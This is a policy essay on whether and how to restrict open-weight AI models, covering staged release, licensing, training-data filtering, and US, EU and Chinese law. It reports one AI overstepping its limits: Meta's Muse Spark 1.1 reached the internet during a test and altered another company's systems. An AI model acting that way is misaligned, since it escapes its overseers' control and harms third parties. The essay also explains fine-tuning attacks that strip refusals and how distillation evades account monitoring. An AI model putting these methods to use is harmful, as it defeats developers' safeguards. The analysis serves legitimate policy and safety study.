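The simplest option for a firm is to keep its weights private and sell access through its own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models. In China, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back some of its largest Qwen models while publishing most of the rest. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue from paid access. A government that wants fewer releases may therefore find support among the people responsible for a company's revenue.

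In a staged release, a firm gives trusted users access before others. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Zhipu was also giving chosen security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Zhipu held back the weights for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and had published them within about ten weeks.

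Anthropic could have ended its release at any point, but once Zhipu had published its weights, the only lasting benefit of the delay was the flaws Anthropic's partners had already fixed. Ten weeks is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but not in hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

### Licensing above a capability line

Under a licensing scheme, a firm would need permission to publish any model above a certain level of ability. The regulator would have to test both the model the firm built and the altered versions releasers could make from it. A tester would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on specialist material, give it useful tools and measure how much it helped with tasks such as designing a pathogen.

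OpenAI tried a version of this on itself before it published gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and this helped persuade the company to publish. A public regulator could ask every firm to run the same experiment, and could then repeat it independently.

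The hard part of limiting releases is deciding which models to restrict. Huang Li, a Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung and Wang discuss, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help work out how to synthesize components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published weights could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover most good programming models, since finding a security flaw is much like finding any other bug.

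A regulator could instead compare each model with those already public, and allow a release that adds little to what they can do. That is sensible for any single decision, but the limit on capability then rises with every release. If one foreign firm published a dangerous model, every other firm could argue that releasing a similar model made no difference.

A capability line also has to account for later training. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 only by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, which was already public, and it improved the model's hacking partly by letting it practise in controlled environments. Any other company with enough money and skill could have attempted the same with the published weights. So a regulator who approved GLM-5.2 based on its test scores would also have approved a good starting point for a stronger model.

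Limits based on training compute avoid these judgements but can miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, which is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The model still scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

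A firm can also try to make a model that never learned the dangerous material. A user who removed its refusals would then get little dangerous information from it.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

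The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. By the usual rule of thumb, though, the longest attack takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly a quarter of an hour on 16 H100 chips. A filtered model's main protection is the difficulty of finding that much specialist text, which would be easier for a well-read biologist than for a hobbyist.

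Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Larger models may be able to work out some of the missing facts from the general science they have learned, and an experiment on small models can't rule this out.

Hacking knowledge has proved harder to filter out than biology knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor. Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark data, that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3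 at attacks like those they had tested.

A likely reason for the difference is that dangerous biology depends on particular facts, many of them in a fairly small specialist literature, whereas hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. If a firm removed everything useful for hacking from a model, nobody would want that model for writing software.

### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning

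Most open models rely on training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually undo that training. Safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but answered after a few repeated requests.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes one way to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes little progress. The resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while ordinary safeguards fail much sooner.

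Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat protection that had looked solid in the original tests. The defenders had in effect trained their models against particular attackers, and a real attacker may behave differently. Because a single successful attack is enough, a safeguard that stops most attempts may still fail within weeks.

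The evidence so far favours filtering over safeguards added afterwards, at least for biology. Both could make sense for a borderline model, where the aim is to discourage casual misuse, but neither gives a firm good reason to release a model that would be very dangerous without its protections.

### How distillation spreads what firms withhold

If a firm keeps its model's weights private but sells access, other developers can still train on the model's answers. To distil the model, a developer collects its answers to a large set of prompts and fine-tunes a weaker model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked reasoning, the weaker model can learn some of the method as well as the results.

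Collecting the answers is cheap by the standards of AI companies. At $10 per million text fragments, a million answers of 2,000 fragments each would cost $20,000. A buyer who spread the work over 1,000 accounts would need only 1,000 answers from each, which would look much like ordinary use. The seller can make this harder by checking customers' identities, hiding the model's reasoning and looking for groups of accounts that send similar requests, but these measures also burden honest customers.

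Distillation can't copy answers that a closed model refuses to give, such as how to enhance pathogens. But it does transfer general skill in reasoning and programming, which someone can later combine with specialist data. Withholding weights therefore limits the spread of specific dangerous knowledge more than the spread of general ability.

The developers who gain most from distillation already have a strong model and plenty of compute. Grassroots groups usually benefit indirectly, by downloading a model that a company has distilled from a closed one and published. Restricting releases by the frontier firm does little to prevent this if its competitors can train on its models' answers and face no such restriction.

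### What American law covers

The United States came close to controlling weights directly in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, which would have helped keep them from foreign rivals. But it exempted any model whose weights were already published, so a firm could still have released an equally capable model to everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the framework two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang reported in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it.

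The government then restricted two closed models instead. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The department later reversed the directive, but by then foreign users had lost some of their trust in American suppliers. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argues that the policy of denying models to foreigners is misguided.

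Nobody could have switched off a model whose weights were published, which gives foreign companies a reason to rely on one. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Saif Khan, who expected that after the episode much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

Officials turned their attention to Chinese open models in July, after the release of Kimi K3. Another Lawfare commentary notes that proposals ranged from banning American companies from using the models to making companies that host them liable, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". A ban limited to companies would not have stopped individuals from downloading the models.

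The administration has also set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He cites Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a test through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, yet the review would apparently not cover it.

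MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory for both kinds of model and to ban any that fail. Critics say testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. He replies that this is no reason to omit the safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards removed would answer the objection more directly.

MacCarthy would enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies, both of which are subject to American law. That would probably keep a forbidden model away from most businesses and casual users. He underestimates how easily a determined person could get the file another way, as people did with LLaMA, but he is right that a law can be worth having even if some people break it.

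European law, as written, goes further. The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but not from the duties for models that pose a systemic risk. It doesn't ban publication outright, and its effect depends largely on whether regulators look beyond the compute threshold, which Kimi K2.5 fell below.

### China's proposals

Beijing has more influence than Washington over the supply of strong open models, since most of the best ones are Chinese. Until 2026 it mainly encouraged their release. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed to divide open-source AI into tiers:

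- Developers could publish basic, general-purpose technology after registering it with the authorities.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
- Firms would normally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would share it only within strict limits.

The Commerce Ministry then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring public release.

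On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would prohibit or restrict. The draft adds 40 items, 23 of them concerning AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The targets include the highest-ranked general models, according to an analysis in the trade publication DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

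The draft's rules on access may matter more than the list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but excludes access through a company's own interface. A Chinese firm could therefore keep selling foreigners access to its model but would need permission to give them the model itself. If officials treat a public upload as an export, the rule would discourage firms from publishing their best weights and push them towards selling access instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

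Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But the CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models. The ministries can still change the text. Firms may export restricted technologies with a licence, so the effect will depend on how many licences the ministries grant.

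Beijing has strong reasons to grant them. Open models help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to weights they can inspect. These models have also won China users across Africa and Latin America. An analyst writing in Tech Policy Press doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, because the authorities already control who can reach large audiences online. A serious attack that used a Chinese open model against Chinese companies or infrastructure seems more likely to prompt one.

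### The case against restricting open weights

Industry responded quickly to the July proposals for a ban. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July and signed by more than 230 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Ollama and LM Studio.

The signatories argue that open models promote competition and independence from suppliers, but concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of released models. They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

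The argument that open models help defenders is strongest for people whom a staged release would miss. Anthropic can give large software makers early access, but it can't vet every volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Those volunteers can get an open model without asking anyone. It is unclear how far this offsets the help that open models give attackers. Ament and colleagues report results with Firefox but make no claim about the overall balance between defence and attack.

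Events in the autumn made some supporters of open models less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people began calling "Black October". Lambert sees it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialize, but he also takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, because they are rushing to repair old flaws. Disclosures can rise because of defenders as well as attackers, and closed models can find flaws too, so the wave is weak evidence about open weights in particular.

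Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a more economic version of the case. It proposes ending export controls that miss their aims and focusing more on the firms that provide access to models, which are often best placed to act against misuse. This is more useful for the largest models, which most people can run only on someone else's machines, than for models that fit on a laptop.

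### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He states that his company has never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. According to The Next Web (2026), instead of a ban he wants controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

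The two sides disagree less about distillation than it seems. The signatories defend it as a common technique but accept targeted action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The two sides still have to agree on what is unlawful, since a company's terms of service may forbid things that no statute does.

Testing divides them more. A single standard for all models is harder for open models to meet, because a closed model can pass if its developer watches for misuse and can block users, while an open model has to be safe without those protections. A strict test would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Amodei might say this is the purpose of the test, but his critics could reasonably answer that he should call it a restriction on open weights.

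Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects that safety rules could entrench the largest firms. OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry letter two days later. On the other side, Nvidia and the cloud companies earn more when thousands of customers run their own models. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

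### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Another objection is that restrictions may displace the danger instead of reducing it. If only American firms stopped publishing models, users would switch to Chinese ones. If every large firm stopped, some users would turn to leaked or altered copies on unmoderated sites, where neither the developer nor a safety researcher could see what they were doing.

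Most of the evidence for displacement is about which country's models people use. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Just Security argues that closing down American open development would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. That would give users an alternative, but it would not remove the dangerous models from circulation.

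Countries with little compute would lose the most, because published weights are one of the few ways they can have AI they control. As one alternative, researchers have proposed chips that enforce agreed limits on how a model is used, so that a country could run a powerful model locally. Nobody has yet built such a system at scale, and the country would depend on whoever designed the chips.

The objection is strongest against broad bans. Requiring a licence only for the few models that could help cause mass casualties would leave nearly all open models available, including those that schools and clinics are likely to use. The objection is harder to meet for hacking, because the models that worry governments are also among the best at ordinary programming.

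### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the United States, any rule against publishing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

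Weights fit the second case better than the first. They are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand or can read as an argument. But researchers do study them, and a developer who publishes a model for others to examine can fairly claim to be communicating something.

The rule's design would also matter. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, as a licensing rule would. The government would have a better chance with a narrow rule based on a model's measured ability to help make weapons than with one based on its political content. Sanctions on Chinese developers may also face a legal obstacle. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions gives the president no power to restrict trade in "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.
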